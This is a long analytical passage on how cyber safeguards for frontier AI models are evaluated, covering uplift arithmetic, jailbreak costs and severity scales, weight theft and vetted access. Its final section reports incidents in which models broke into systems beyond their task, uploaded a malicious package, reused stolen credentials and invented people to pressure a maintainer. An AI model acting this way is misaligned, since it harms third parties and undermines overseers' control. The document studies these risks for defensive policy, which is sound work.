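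These cases provide little evidence about Fable 5's classifiers, because the attackers didn't have to get past them. Even Opus 4.6, a later model, had no safeguards that blocked cyber requests. But the cases show that trained refusals and monitoring failed to prevent serious misuse of much weaker models, and that attackers will put real effort into getting around refusals.

Threat reports, however detailed, can also describe only the attackers a company has caught. A rise in reported cases may mean that misuse has increased or that detection has improved, and a fall may mean that the safeguards are working or that attackers have become better at hiding. The reports also can't show what the same people would have managed with another model or with ordinary hacking tools.

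A controlled trial with people could answer that last question. Researchers would give the same hacking tasks to three randomly chosen groups, one with the guarded version, one with the restricted version, and one with only the best tools otherwise available. Comparing the first and third groups would show how much help still gets through the safeguards, and comparing the first and second would show how much help the safeguards block. The red-team tests of Fable and Astra instead measure whether a determined tester can get the model to do a forbidden task.

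Volunteers in such a trial who have only a few hours and no criminal motive may give up after the first block, which would make the guarded version look safer than it is. To avoid this, the organizers would have to recruit experienced jailbreakers and give them days, making the trial slow and expensive. By the time it finished, the developer might well have replaced both the model and its classifiers.

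### What the safeguards cost other users

A developer could get a perfect score on every test above by blocking all requests that mention software, so judging the safeguards also requires knowing how much legitimate work they block.

At launch, Fable 5's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. This figure covers biology, chemistry and attempts to copy the model as well as cybersecurity. It includes requests that the classifiers were right to block, so it is not a false-positive rate. But attackers are rare, so most of the blocked sessions were probably harmless. For example, if 10 sessions in 10,000 were malicious and the safeguards triggered in 500, including all 10 malicious ones, the other 490 would be harmless.

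This drawback hardly shows up in the usual test for excessive caution. When Anthropic gave Fable 5 harmless requests on sensitive subjects through the programming interface, it declined only 0.01% of them. That test covers many subjects besides hacking. Also, a request that falls back to Opus 4.8, a weaker model than the one the user chose, normally still gets an answer, so it presumably doesn't count as declined.

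Being sent back to Opus is a minor nuisance for most customers. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, thezvi argues that people who complain about this happening 5% of the time are making the wrong comparison, because the practical alternative to Fable 5 with strict safeguards was Opus 100% of the time, not Fable 5 with looser safeguards. If Anthropic could not have released the model safely with looser classifiers, even an annoyed customer is better off than before.

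The argument is much weaker for people who work in security. Even if the average is 5%, the safeguards can trigger constantly for some groups. For penetration testers, or researchers who look for flaws in compiled programs, Fable 5 may hand over most of their work to Opus 4.8, so they gain almost nothing from the new model. They can apply for vetted access, but in September Anthropic's verification program for cyber work still offered them only Opus 5, with Mythos 5.1 to follow "in the near future".

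To measure how much Fable 5.1 had reduced false alarms for defenders, Anthropic sampled cyber-related sessions from Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 and used an AI model to pick out the purely defensive ones. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of these than Fable 5, but more than Opus 5. The samples come from users of older models, and the result also depends on how the AI model classified sessions as defensive. It's still better evidence than an average over all customers, because it concerns the people the safeguards affect most.

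OpenAI also warned before launching Astra that its checks might slow or stop legitimate work, including long tasks and work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. Daybreak Blue removes many of these obstacles for verified defenders, and Astra completes every task for them in OpenAI's test of finding, analyzing and patching flaws. But even for them, Astra fully completes only 3.5% of the requests in a separate test of advanced cyber work.

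It would help if developers always published results from the same test showing how often their safeguards allow harmful requests and how often they block harmless ones. SecureBio did this for Astra's biology safeguards. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests it should have refused, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it allowed 95.3% of harmless requests, down from 99%. With similar figures for cyber safeguards, outsiders could see how much of an improvement in safety came from distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones more accurately, and how much came from blocking more requests of every kind.

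## How the remaining uplift is estimated

A safeguard that blocks 95% of attempts prevents fewer than 95% of attacks, because some of the people it blocks will succeed with other tools. To estimate how much danger a safeguarded version adds, an analyst needs to know how often attackers succeed without the model, how often they would succeed with the unguarded model, and how often the safeguards fail.

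### The arithmetic

Let p0 be an attacker's chance of success with the best freely available tools, p1 the chance with the unguarded model, and q the share of attempts in which the safeguards fail. If they hold, the attacker is left with the free tools and a chance of p0. If they fail, the chance is p1. On average, the attacker's chance with the guarded model is

p0 + q(p1 − p0)

The difference p1 − p0 is the uplift from the unguarded model, and q is the fraction of it that gets through.

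For example, if p0 is 2%, p1 is 10% and q is 5%, an attacker using the guarded model has a 2.4% chance of success. Out of 1,000 attackers, 20 would succeed with free tools, 100 with the unguarded model and 24 with the guarded one, so the unguarded model would add 80 successful attacks and the guarded one would add 4. Nobody has measured p0, p1 or q for real attackers. Benchmarks give a rough idea of p1 and red-team tests give a rough idea of q, but both are run under artificial conditions.

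An "attempt" here is a whole attack, however many requests it takes, so the refusal rate per request can't simply be used as q. Suppose an attack needs ten requests to get past the safeguards, and each does so half the time, independently of the others. All ten get through in about one attack in a thousand (0.5¹⁰ = 1/1,024). Safeguards that look poor on single requests would then stop nearly all such attacks.

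That result depends heavily on the steps being independent. An attacker who can try each step three times gets past it 87.5% of the time, and completes all ten steps in about 26% of attacks. Account bans are partly meant to prevent these retries. A universal jailbreak removes the independence altogether. If half the attackers have one and the rest get nothing, the safeguards still block half of all requests, but q for the whole attack rises from one in a thousand to one in two, because the same people get through every step. An attacker who needs the model for only one difficult step also has to get past the safeguards once instead of ten times.

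| Illustrative case | Chance without a safeguard failure | Chance with the unguarded model | Share of attacks in which safeguards fail | Chance with the guarded model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 2% | 10% | 5% | 2.4% |
| Twenty independent tries at the whole attack, one failure being enough | 2% | 10% | 64% | 7.1% |
| Ten independent steps, each passing half the time | 2% | 10% | 0.1% | 2.01% |
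| Half the attackers have a universal jailbreak | 2% | 10% | 50% | 6% |
| Better free tools | 8% | 10% | 5% | 8.1% |
| Blocked requests go to a weaker model | 5% | 10% | 5% | 5.25% |

If open models raise p0, the attacker's chance of success without the model, to 8%, the unguarded model adds only two percentage points and the guarded one adds 0.1. The guarded model's uplift has then fallen by three quarters, but the attacker's overall chance of success with it has more than tripled, from 2.4% to 8.1%.

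When the Fable 5 apps hand a blocked request to Opus 4.8, an attacker can use whatever Opus 4.8 provides, so tighter classifiers on Fable 5 won't reduce the remaining uplift below that level. That level could be fairly high. Anthropic's results on CyScenarioBench, the set of multi-step attacks, were 16.6% for Opus 4.8 and 36.7% for Mythos 5, according to *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of public evidence by the research group Epoch AI. Opus 4.8 has its own safeguards, so a real attacker would presumably get less from it than the benchmark score suggests.

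Whether that help counts against Fable 5 depends on what the model is compared with. In the illustration, the attacker is 3.25 points better off than with free tools, but only 0.25 points better off than with the weaker model, which was already on sale. Anthropic made the second kind of comparison when it concluded that Fable 5 gives no uplift over Opus 4.8. That conclusion may be correct even if Fable 5 gives an attacker more help than any free tool does.

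The formula also leaves out the number of attacks. A model that halves the cost of an attack might double the number of people who attempt one, even if each attempt is no more likely to succeed. Estimating total harm requires multiplying the number of attempts by the chance that each succeeds and by the damage each success does.

### Safeguards as a delay

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) replaces the single number q with the effort it takes to get past the safeguards. Its hypothetical developer hires red teamers to attack an AI assistant and records how much work they need to get harmful answers. The developer puts this estimate into an "uplift model", along with assumptions about how many people attempt to cause harm, how much effort they are willing to spend, and how their chances improve with effort, with and without the assistant.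 The model estimates the expected harm, which the developer can compare with the level it has decided to accept.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack takes 30 weeks with free tools and six with the unguarded model, and that evading the safeguards adds eight weeks. Someone willing to work for ten weeks would succeed with the unguarded model but not with the guarded one, which takes 14. Someone willing to work for 26 weeks would succeed with the guarded model but not with free tools. Someone willing to work for a year would succeed even with free tools, so the guarded model would only save them 16 weeks.

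In this example, the safeguards stop only the attackers who would give up between six and 14 weeks. The number of such attackers is largely guesswork, because nobody can survey criminals about how long they would persist. This is a weakness of the method, but the simpler formula relies on the same guess, which is included in q rather than shown separately.

On these numbers, the five days that experts at Trajectory Labs spent adapting an earlier jailbreak would be a very small delay. But a beginner might need months, or never manage it, so one figure for the delay can't cover everyone. The delay can also disappear as soon as somebody publishes the method. Clymer and colleagues therefore have the developer continue red-teaming after release and use the results to update the risk estimate, so that if jailbreaks start to require less effort, the developer sees the estimated risk rise while there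 is still time to respond.

The difficulty of breaking a model's safeguards can also be measured in money. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, published in July 2026 by the research group FAR.AI, reports that the cost varied more than a hundredfold among the four models tested. For xAI's Grok 4.5, $24 was enough to develop an attack that worked in the cyber domain. The testers found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimate that an attacker would probably have to spend more than $14,000 to find one, if one exists.

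That might put off a hobbyist, but hardly the extortionist in Anthropic's August 2025 report, who sometimes demanded more than $500,000. The low price of breaking Grok also affects the baseline, because an attacker blocked by Fable 5's safeguards can jailbreak a less protected rival model. The "best tools otherwise available" should arguably include every closed model that costs a few dollars to break, as well as models that are free to download.

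### Costing an attack stage by stage

Another way to estimate uplift is to assess how much a model reduces the time, money or skill needed for the most demanding stages of an attack. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) divide an attack into stages, such as scouting the target, finding a way in, writing the exploit and keeping control of the compromised machines. They used more than 12,000 recorded cases involving AI and cyberattacks to select seven typical patterns of attack. For each pattern, they asked which stages take attackers the most time, money or skill, and then looked for tests of how well AI does at those stages.

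How much a model reduces the cost of an attack depends on which stages it makes cheaper. In an invented example, an attack costs $100,000, of which $2,000 is for choosing a target, $10,000 for finding a flaw, $60,000 for writing the exploit, and $28,000 for moving through the network and taking the data. A model that cuts the cost of choosing a target by 90% reduces the total to $98,200, while one that cuts the cost of writing the exploit by 90% reduces it to $46,000. The two models could have the same average score on a benchmark that weights every stage equally.

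The method also gives a developer a reason to place its strictest safeguards at the expensive stages. Anthropic does roughly this by letting all users search source code for flaws but blocking exploit writing. If safeguards raise the cost of the exploit back to $60,000, they undo most of the savings in this example, even though the model still helps with everything else.

Bottlenecks shift, however. Epoch AI's page *Open-weight models* describes an October 2026 test in which GLM-5.3, a downloadable model from the Chinese company Z.ai, turned security fixes for Firefox into working one-click exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had published the fixes but not yet shipped them to users. An attacker who can buy that stage for $1,000 gains little from getting Fable 5 to do it, so blocking Fable 5 there protects almost nobody. But a published fix reveals where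 the flaw is, and the test doesn't show that GLM-5.3 could exploit flaws nobody has reported.

Rodriguez and colleagues concluded in 2025 that the models available then were unlikely, by themselves, to give attackers breakthrough abilities. That conclusion is out of date, and any cost table for cyberattacks will probably need revising every few months.

### Grading a single jailbreak

All these estimates change when someone reports a new jailbreak, and the developer then has to decide how severe it is. In July 2026 Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale for this purpose, which it had begun to develop with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below it.

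An assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes and adds up the scores:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have. The top score is for output at the level of a domain expert, or output that greatly speeds up experts. If the model produces many supposed flaws and only an expert can tell which are real, the score is lower.
- Breadth is how many targets, tasks or types of attack the same technique works on. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores zero.
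- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill it takes to turn the known technique into a working attack. The skill in question is skill with language models rather than hacking.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A public jailbreak gets full marks, and one that took specialists months to find gets zero.

Assessors can raise the level set by the total, for instance if the jailbreak has exposed a new critical flaw in widely used software or if no quick repair is possible, but they can't lower it.

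If capability gain is zero, scoring stops at CJS-0, even if the jailbreak is public, universal and easy to use. This follows from the arithmetic above, since q makes no difference when p1 equals p0. The rule also makes the whole rating depend on one judgment about what other tools can do. An assessor who overrates those tools will dismiss a serious jailbreak before looking at the other three axes.

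Anthropic illustrates the rule with Log4Shell, a flaw in a logging component that many Java programs use. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw in December 2021, when no other tool could, the jailbreak would get a serious rating. If a jailbroken present-day model does the same, the rating is zero, because the flaw is now public and every scanner detects it.

The nearest thing to an agreed successor is the Jailbreak Rating Framework, which the Frontier Model Forum released in November 2026. The Forum is an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic (Kumari, *Explained*). Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* calls the two documents strikingly similar, but found no confirmation that Anthropic helped write the new one. Version 1.0 is open for comments until December 21, and the Forum advises against relying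 on it before then.

The Forum scores four factors from zero to three, and they are nearly the same as Anthropic's. Capability gain and scope make up the severity of a jailbreak, and ease of deployment and ease of discovery make up its likelihood. Capability gain again limits the result. As Tom's Hardware explains, getting a model to flood a website with traffic doesn't help an attacker much, because criminals already sell that service. The jailbreak would score higher if it produced a better attack than the ones on sale. Developers should still deal with a jailbreak that scores zero, but through ordinary security procedures.

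A jailbreak gets the top score for capability gain if it makes the model about as useful for attacks as it would be without safeguards. So the Forum measures the bottom of the scale against tools that are already available and the top against the unguarded model. This works well when the unguarded model is far more useful for attacks than those tools, but if it is only slightly more useful, a complete jailbreak could fit both ends of the scale, and two assessors might reasonably score it very differently.

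### Whose uplift counts

Beginners and state hacking teams have different values of p0 and p1, so anyone who reports a single figure for uplift is choosing, without saying so, which group to protect against. People who worry about beginners point out that there are far more of them, and that a model can supply the skill they lack. People who worry about states reply that a beginner with a good exploit still won't know how to use it, whereas a professional team can turn a small advantage into an attack on a power grid.

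Whether helping beginners or state teams adds more harm depends partly on how much damage each group does. If a model raises the success rate of 1,000 beginners from 0.1% to 1%, and each success does $1 million in damage, it adds nine successful attacks and $9 million in damage. If the same model raises the success rate of ten state teams from 60% to 70%, and each success does $500 million in damage, it adds one successful attack and $500 million in damage. The beginners' success rate rises tenfold, but the state teams cause nearly all the added damage. The beginners would cause most of it if there were a million of them, or if each successful state attack did less than $9 million in damage.

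Anthropic's scale emphasizes experts, since it measures whether a jailbreak helps people who already know the field "and not only novices". Its threshold for known chemical and biological weapons concerns people with basic technical training. The difference is defensible. Few people can make a pathogen, so the main danger is that more people will become able to. Thousands of people can already break into computers, so a cyber model probably does most harm by helping them work faster.

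But safeguards are least likely to stop the attackers for whom, on this view, they matter most. A state team can pay for months of jailbreaking, try to steal the weights, or use its own government's models. Its p0 may already be higher than outsiders know, and its q may approach one. Classifiers probably have the largest effect on experienced criminals with moderate funds, who can use a partial answer but can't fund a long search for a universal jailbreak. An uplift study that recruits only students, or only elite hackers, would not include them.

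### How far ahead the unguarded models are

The gap between p1 and p0 is often expressed as the number of months free models take to catch up. In its June review, Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index and found that Mythos Preview, the first Mythos model, was about seven months ahead of the trend among leading models (90% confidence interval, three to 13 months). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Most of those benchmarks test exploit development, where Epoch AI considers Mythos Preview a clear advance.

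Mythos Preview's advantage in finding flaws is much less certain. Across 21 organizations, reports of high and critical vulnerabilities exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April and 262% in May, after Mythos Preview became available to partners. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in usage credits, and older models might have found many of the same flaws if somebody had paid for the search. The startup AISLE says that even some small open models can recognize several of the flaws Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview's abilities. In curl, which is heavily audited, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Its real advantage may be that it saves reviewers time, since it generally raises fewer false alarms and is better at judging which flaws are serious.

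In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that downloadable models were four to seven months behind the leading closed models at hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares GLM-5.2, then the best open model AISI had tested, with older closed models. On separate hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, at every level of difficulty from technically trained beginner to expert. On a simulated attack against a company network, it got only about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. CAISI, the US government's center for testing AI models, likewise judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

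In October, Epoch AI estimated the gap at six to seven months, based on GLM-5.3. That doesn't necessarily mean the gap has widened since July, because Epoch AI and AISI use different tests. AISI had also warned that its figure couldn't be used to predict whether open models would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

If the October figure held for Mythos 5, which came out in June, a free model would match it around December 2026 or January 2027. The safeguards on Fable 5 would then have given defenders about half a year to repair their software, unless attackers had bypassed the safeguards. AISI also describes the gap as preparation time.

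An average in months also hides large differences between tasks. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a benchmark of known vulnerabilities, and Mythos 5 scored 83.8%. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 scored 78%. In a six-hour test on another set of exploit tasks, GLM-5.3 completed 130 and Mythos 5 completed 247. The close CyberGym scores may not show that the two models are equally capable, since Epoch AI suspects that models have essentially reached the top of that benchmark.

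In June, Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that open models had advanced so far that restricting Mythos no longer mattered much. The later measurements support the weaker claim that open models are close behind and a restriction is useful only for a short time. But in exploit development, which the safeguards on Fable 5 mainly target, Mythos 5 still had a substantial lead over GLM-5.3.

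Price matters as well as skill. At list prices, a long run on AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, the last two both open Chinese models. DeepSeek didn't get as far, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for the price of one Opus run. A comparison that gives each model the same number of attempts will therefore understate what the open models offer.

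### Whether a tier should lapse as the baseline rises

A tier based on uplift over current tools stops applying once a free model catches up. Google DeepMind's cyber level could be read as this kind of tier. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) called the choice of baseline an open question for the industry. The Forum has since chosen a moving baseline for rating jailbreaks, but those ratings guide urgent repairs and have to reflect what attackers can do that week, whereas a tier lasts much longer.

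There is a reasonable case for letting the label lapse. A permanent label could keep a model under strict controls years after the model has become ordinary, when the controls no longer prevent much harm.

Uplift measured against a moving baseline can fall to zero whether the world has become safer or more dangerous. In the Log4Shell example, scanners now detect the flaw and defenders know to look for it, so the world is safer than in 2021. Uplift also falls to zero when a free model becomes able to write the same exploits as Mythos 5, but then attackers have gained a tool and the world is more dangerous.

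Comparing each new model with the best one already released can miss a slow increase. Suppose an attacker's chance of success starts at 2%, and six companies release models one after another, each raising it by one percentage point. Each company can truthfully report that its model adds one point, but together the six releases have raised the chance to 8%.

OpenAI's fixed 2021 baseline for biology avoids this, because the sixth model then counts as adding six points. But almost every competent model may eventually be above the threshold, including free ones that nobody can withdraw, and buyers and regulators will then no longer be able to use the label to identify which models deserve the most attention. Testing against the baseline also becomes harder over time, because volunteers in a control group can't easily be restricted to what was on the internet in 2021.

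A fixed baseline suits the capability tier better because the tier is supposed to describe the model. Current uplift is more useful for deciding how strict a particular release's safeguards need to be. A developer could then relax a classifier when free tools catch up, without recording the model as less capable.

Even then, it would need evidence for the specific task the classifier blocks. GLM-5.3's score on CyberGym is no reason to unblock exploit writing. The free tool should also be one that nobody can withdraw, such as a model people have already downloaded, because xAI could repair Grok next week. It also matters when the tool became available. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported in August that Z.ai was giving only selected security partners access to GLM-5.3, in controlled environments. Its scores were already public, but an ordinary criminal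 could not yet download the model.

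## Risks that the public version's safeguards do not reach

Fable 5's classifiers reduce the help an attacker can get by sending it requests. They do not protect against misuse by someone who steals the weights, by employees who use the model without filters, or by partners for whom Anthropic has switched the filters off. They may also fail to stop the model from doing damage that nobody asked for. The strongest practical argument for putting both versions in one tier is that these risks come from the weights themselves, and most of them would be just as large if the classifiers were perfect.

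### Theft of the weights

Stolen weights come without the outer safeguards. Google DeepMind (2025) gave this as a reason for tying security to capability, since access to the weights "allows removal of most safeguards". The risk is the same whether a thief takes the weights from the servers that run Fable 5 or those that run Mythos 5.

OpenAI requires security controls for every High rating, and for a High rating in AI self-improvement it requires nothing else, according to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. For Astra, OpenAI encrypted the weights, added isolated test environments, and limited network and tool access. It now applies its strictest security to all work involving Astra or its specialized cyber models.

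*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a deployment standard against misuse and a security standard against theft of the model's weights. Anthropic narrowed the security standard in May 2025, the same month it first applied the protections. According to Anthropic's policy change log (2026), the standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state from the threats it covered, but after the change it excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. A model could therefore meet the standard and still be open to theft by a skilled employee.

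In April 2026, by contrast, Google DeepMind raised its security for misuse risks to "Security Level 2+", according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update. Level 2 comes from a five-level scale by the research organization RAND, and the plus stands for added protection against insiders and well-funded attackers who don't work for a state. None of these standards guarantees protection against a determined government.

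In April 2026, Anthropic concluded that its exposure was growing faster than its defenses, partly because Mythos was now worth stealing for well-resourced attackers. It therefore moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new features, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It also cut the number of accounts with standing access to the weights and blocked outbound traffic from its computing clusters by default. Anthropic's account mentions no actual theft of weights.

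Restricting Fable 5 would do little to prevent theft of the model's weights. If Anthropic took it off the market, the weights would still be in its data centers and still be worth stealing. The one complication is that Anthropic also sells the model through other companies' platforms, and a popular product probably puts the weights on more machines, with more people looking after them. That justifies strict security conditions for every host, and perhaps a limit on the number of hosts. The same conditions should apply to hosts of Mythos 5, which may have far fewer users but runs on the same weights.

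### Unreleased models inside the company

Staff at AI companies often work with models stronger than any on sale. *Under the Radar*, published by the America First Policy Institute in July 2026, calls these "undisclosed models". The institute, a think tank founded by former Trump administration officials, estimates that they were about two months ahead of the best public models in early 2026. Some delay is unavoidable because staff need weeks after training a model to teach it to refuse harmful requests and to make it cheaper to run. The institute thinks the gap is probably growing now that companies give new models to vetted defenders before releasing them to the public.

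In June the US government set up voluntary testing of powerful models under Executive Order 14409 and briefly put export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The institute argues that both measures leave a loophole. The testing scheme focuses on models that companies plan to release. Officials and developers also work out whether models "under development" qualify, but it is unclear whether agencies can test them at that stage. The export controls named only those two models, so a foreign employee barred from Mythos 5 could still have used a hypothetical "Mythos 5.5".

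The institute worries that a foreign state could steal such a model before US agencies knew it existed, and that employees could use it for attacks. Its evidence about employees is weak. It relies heavily on an estimate that over half of the researchers at leading AI companies are foreign nationals, but nationality indicates very little about what any of them would do. It also gives no example of an employee attacking anyone with an unreleased model. Its concern that agencies might not know about the model is much stronger, because they can't prepare for an ability they have never heard of.

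It offers three policy options:

- Officials could interpret the voluntary scheme as covering internal models. Agencies would then get access as soon as a model matched or beat the company's best on the government's classified cyber tests.
- The president could make that access compulsory for leading companies, for models that meet the government's threshold or probably would if tested.
- Companies could report on their best internal models every month or so, including test scores, known security weaknesses and how much computing power they use to run them. The president could make this voluntary or compulsory.

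Reporting would be the least intrusive option, but it wouldn't let agencies use a new model to find flaws in their own systems before an attacker does. The trigger for all three options causes two problems, because the institute compares each model with the company's own best. A model in training may improve slightly every few days, and each improvement could count as a new record. A second model just below the record wouldn't count, however dangerous it was. Using a fixed level of capability as the trigger would avoid both problems.

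Two incidents later that summer involved models of this kind. One of the models that broke into Hugging Face was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release and has since deactivated and encrypted (OpenAI, 2026). One of Anthropic's incidents involved an internal research model about as capable as Mythos 5. A rule that applies only from release would not have covered either model. Giving Fable 5 the same tier as Mythos 5 would not have covered them either, because tier inheritance between a public and a restricted version applies only once there is a product.

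### Vetted users

Laboratories also switch safeguards off for people they trust. In 2024, Anthropic published plans to choose such partners based on their overall trustworthiness and how beneficial their intended use is. It intended careful vetting to make up for the looser safeguards.

iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* noted in August that Project Glasswing is invitation-only. The project began in April 2026 with Mythos Preview, and all its members could move to Mythos 5 in June. Anthropic adds partners periodically, in consultation with the US government, and planned another program that security organizations could apply to join. The broadest access so far is through Claude Security, which any Enterprise customer can use without joining Glasswing.

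OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (April 2026) argues for giving many more people access to such models, not just a handful of partners, because attackers won't wait. The company's program, Trusted Access for Cyber, grades users by identity, purpose, security and how many others their work protects. Vetting is stricter for more powerful or permissive models. OpenAI planned to include defenders at every level of government, large security and infrastructure companies, and organizations in allied countries. Small hospitals and water utilities would get help through intermediaries.

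In June, the program had one setting with fewer refusals for verified defenders and one specialized model, GPT-5.5-Cyber. In August, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that OpenAI was dividing the program into two tiers and adding GPT-5.6-Cyber, while many defenders were complaining about refusals. By November, according to OpenAI, the levels were as follows.

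| Level | Who can get it | What OpenAI unlocks | Safeguards on Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Any customer | Nothing extra | Standard |
| Daybreak Blue | Verified individuals and organizations doing defensive work | Fewer refusals on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | Standard |
| Daybreak Red | Approved businesses, with a few individual exceptions | Fewer refusals on more models, plus GPT-5.6 Cyber; GPT-6 Cyber needs further approval | Reduced |

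Individuals who want Daybreak Blue must be adults with a paid plan, pass an identity check and sign in with a physical security key. Existing users had until October 1 to get a key. Approved users must turn on the looser setting, may test only systems they own or have permission to test, and can't resell the access or build it into a product for their customers.

Astra is still an exception. OpenAI published its cyber scores in the Daybreak Blue setting, but Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reported in September that the strongest features would go to a small group of testers. OpenAI said that Blue customers would follow, but in November they could still use Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra only with the standard safeguards. So access to OpenAI's weaker models has widened a good deal, while access to its strongest ones remains almost entirely limited to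 approved businesses.

OpenAI also works through Daybreak Cyber Partners, approved companies that use its restricted models on behalf of customers. The customers can review the findings but never get access to the models. This spreads the benefits without adding many people who could misuse the models.

Each expansion of access to the restricted version still adds accounts that someone could steal and employees who could misuse the model. A physical key makes a stolen password nearly useless, but it doesn't stop an approved user with bad intentions or show whether the network being tested belongs to that user. Restricting the public version wouldn't reduce these risks and might well increase them, because defenders who now manage with Fable 5 would have to apply for Mythos 5 instead.

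### Actions nobody asked for

OpenAI considered two ways Astra could cause severe cyber harm: a malicious user could misuse it, or the model could take a harmful, unauthorized action without a malicious user. OpenAI says the second risk applies both inside the company and after release. To address it, OpenAI trains the model to respect limits and uses monitors that check its reasoning and actions and stop whatever looks unauthorized.

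Filters against malicious users may not prevent harm that begins with an innocent request. Suppose a customer asks an agent to repair a broken program, and the agent finds a password in a file and uses it to enter a system the customer never mentioned. A classifier that looks only for harmful requests would not flag this one, though a classifier that also checks the model's actions might detect the break-in.

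Several incidents that came to light between July and September 2026 showed that models will do such things. All of them happened during cyber tests, in which the testers had reduced the safeguards to measure what the models could do.

The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July, including GPT-5.6 Sol and the unreleased prototype, were looking for solutions to a test that OpenAI was running without its production classifiers. The models also refused fewer cyber requests than usual. OpenAI later reported that two outside testing partners had also seen its models exceed a test's intended limits and reach the public internet, again with reduced safeguards.

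Anthropic disclosed four cases, including one from January. Anthropic's cyber safeguards were off. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In the most worrying case, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. Anthropic at first described the cases as closer to operational failures. By September it had concluded that its models had also been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that let them continue.

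The UK's AISI deliberately left the internet connection open and had the companies' cyber classifiers switched off. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 runs of one challenge, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and invented people to pressure the maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. The 17 actions came from nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs (21%), but that percentage is a poor estimate of how often this would happen, because some agents reused accounts that an earlier agent had left behind.

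Supporters of a lower tier for Fable 5 can point out that customers never get the configurations in which this happened. Anthropic found that Fable 5's classifiers would have blocked the three cases it studied in depth, and OpenAI believes its production safeguards would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. This is decent evidence about hacking tasks, which these classifiers are designed to block, but much weaker evidence about a model that strays while doing ordinary office work. Anthropic thinks a model is unlikely to behave this way when nobody has told it to attack anything, which is plausible but hard to verify. Anthropic's separate filter for autonomous actions in products such as Claude Code would have blocked two of the three cases.

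The tendency itself is in the weights, though. At launch, Anthropic reported a low level of misbehavior in Mythos 5 and expected the same of Fable 5. If good results carry over from one version to the other, bad ones should too, so what Mythos 5 did in July is a reason to trust Fable 5 less.

A higher capability tier doesn't necessarily mean a more dangerous model. In OpenAI's tests with decoy targets, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get into systems outside its task 56% of the time, while Astra, which is in the higher tier, never did. In Anthropic's simulation based on Mythos 5's worst case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Mythos 5.1 is at least as good at hacking as Mythos 5, so the improvement didn't come from making the model weaker. These simulation results may not carry over to the real world, because Opus 5 and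 Mythos 5.1 did harm only after stating that they were in a simulation.

### Duties on the weights and duties on the release

The four dangers justify strict rules for the developer, most of which can apply without restricting the public product. OpenAI's requirements for High models already separate security from safeguards against misuse, and Google DeepMind's current *Frontier Safety Framework* also covers security and deployment in separate sections.

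The developer should protect every copy of the model's weights against theft. It should also test what the underlying model can do and how readily it exceeds its instructions, and apply the results to every version. It should monitor its own staff's use of the model from the moment the model becomes dangerous, even if no release is planned. If governments want notice of such models, the duty to give it should start at the same point. These requirements should hold even if Fable 5's classifiers work well.

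Classifiers, jailbreak fixes and limits on who may use a model should be set for each release, because they depend on what a given group of users can get. Anthropic itself applied different rules to different versions after the incidents. It asked every organization that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to work in sealed environments, with no internet access by default. These organizations must also tell the model what it may touch and watch each run as it happens. The rules don't apply to customers using guarded models such as Fable 5. Similar rules for Mythos 5 partners were still in preparation on August 31, almost 12 weeks after the launch, which seems late for a model that runs without cyber safeguards.

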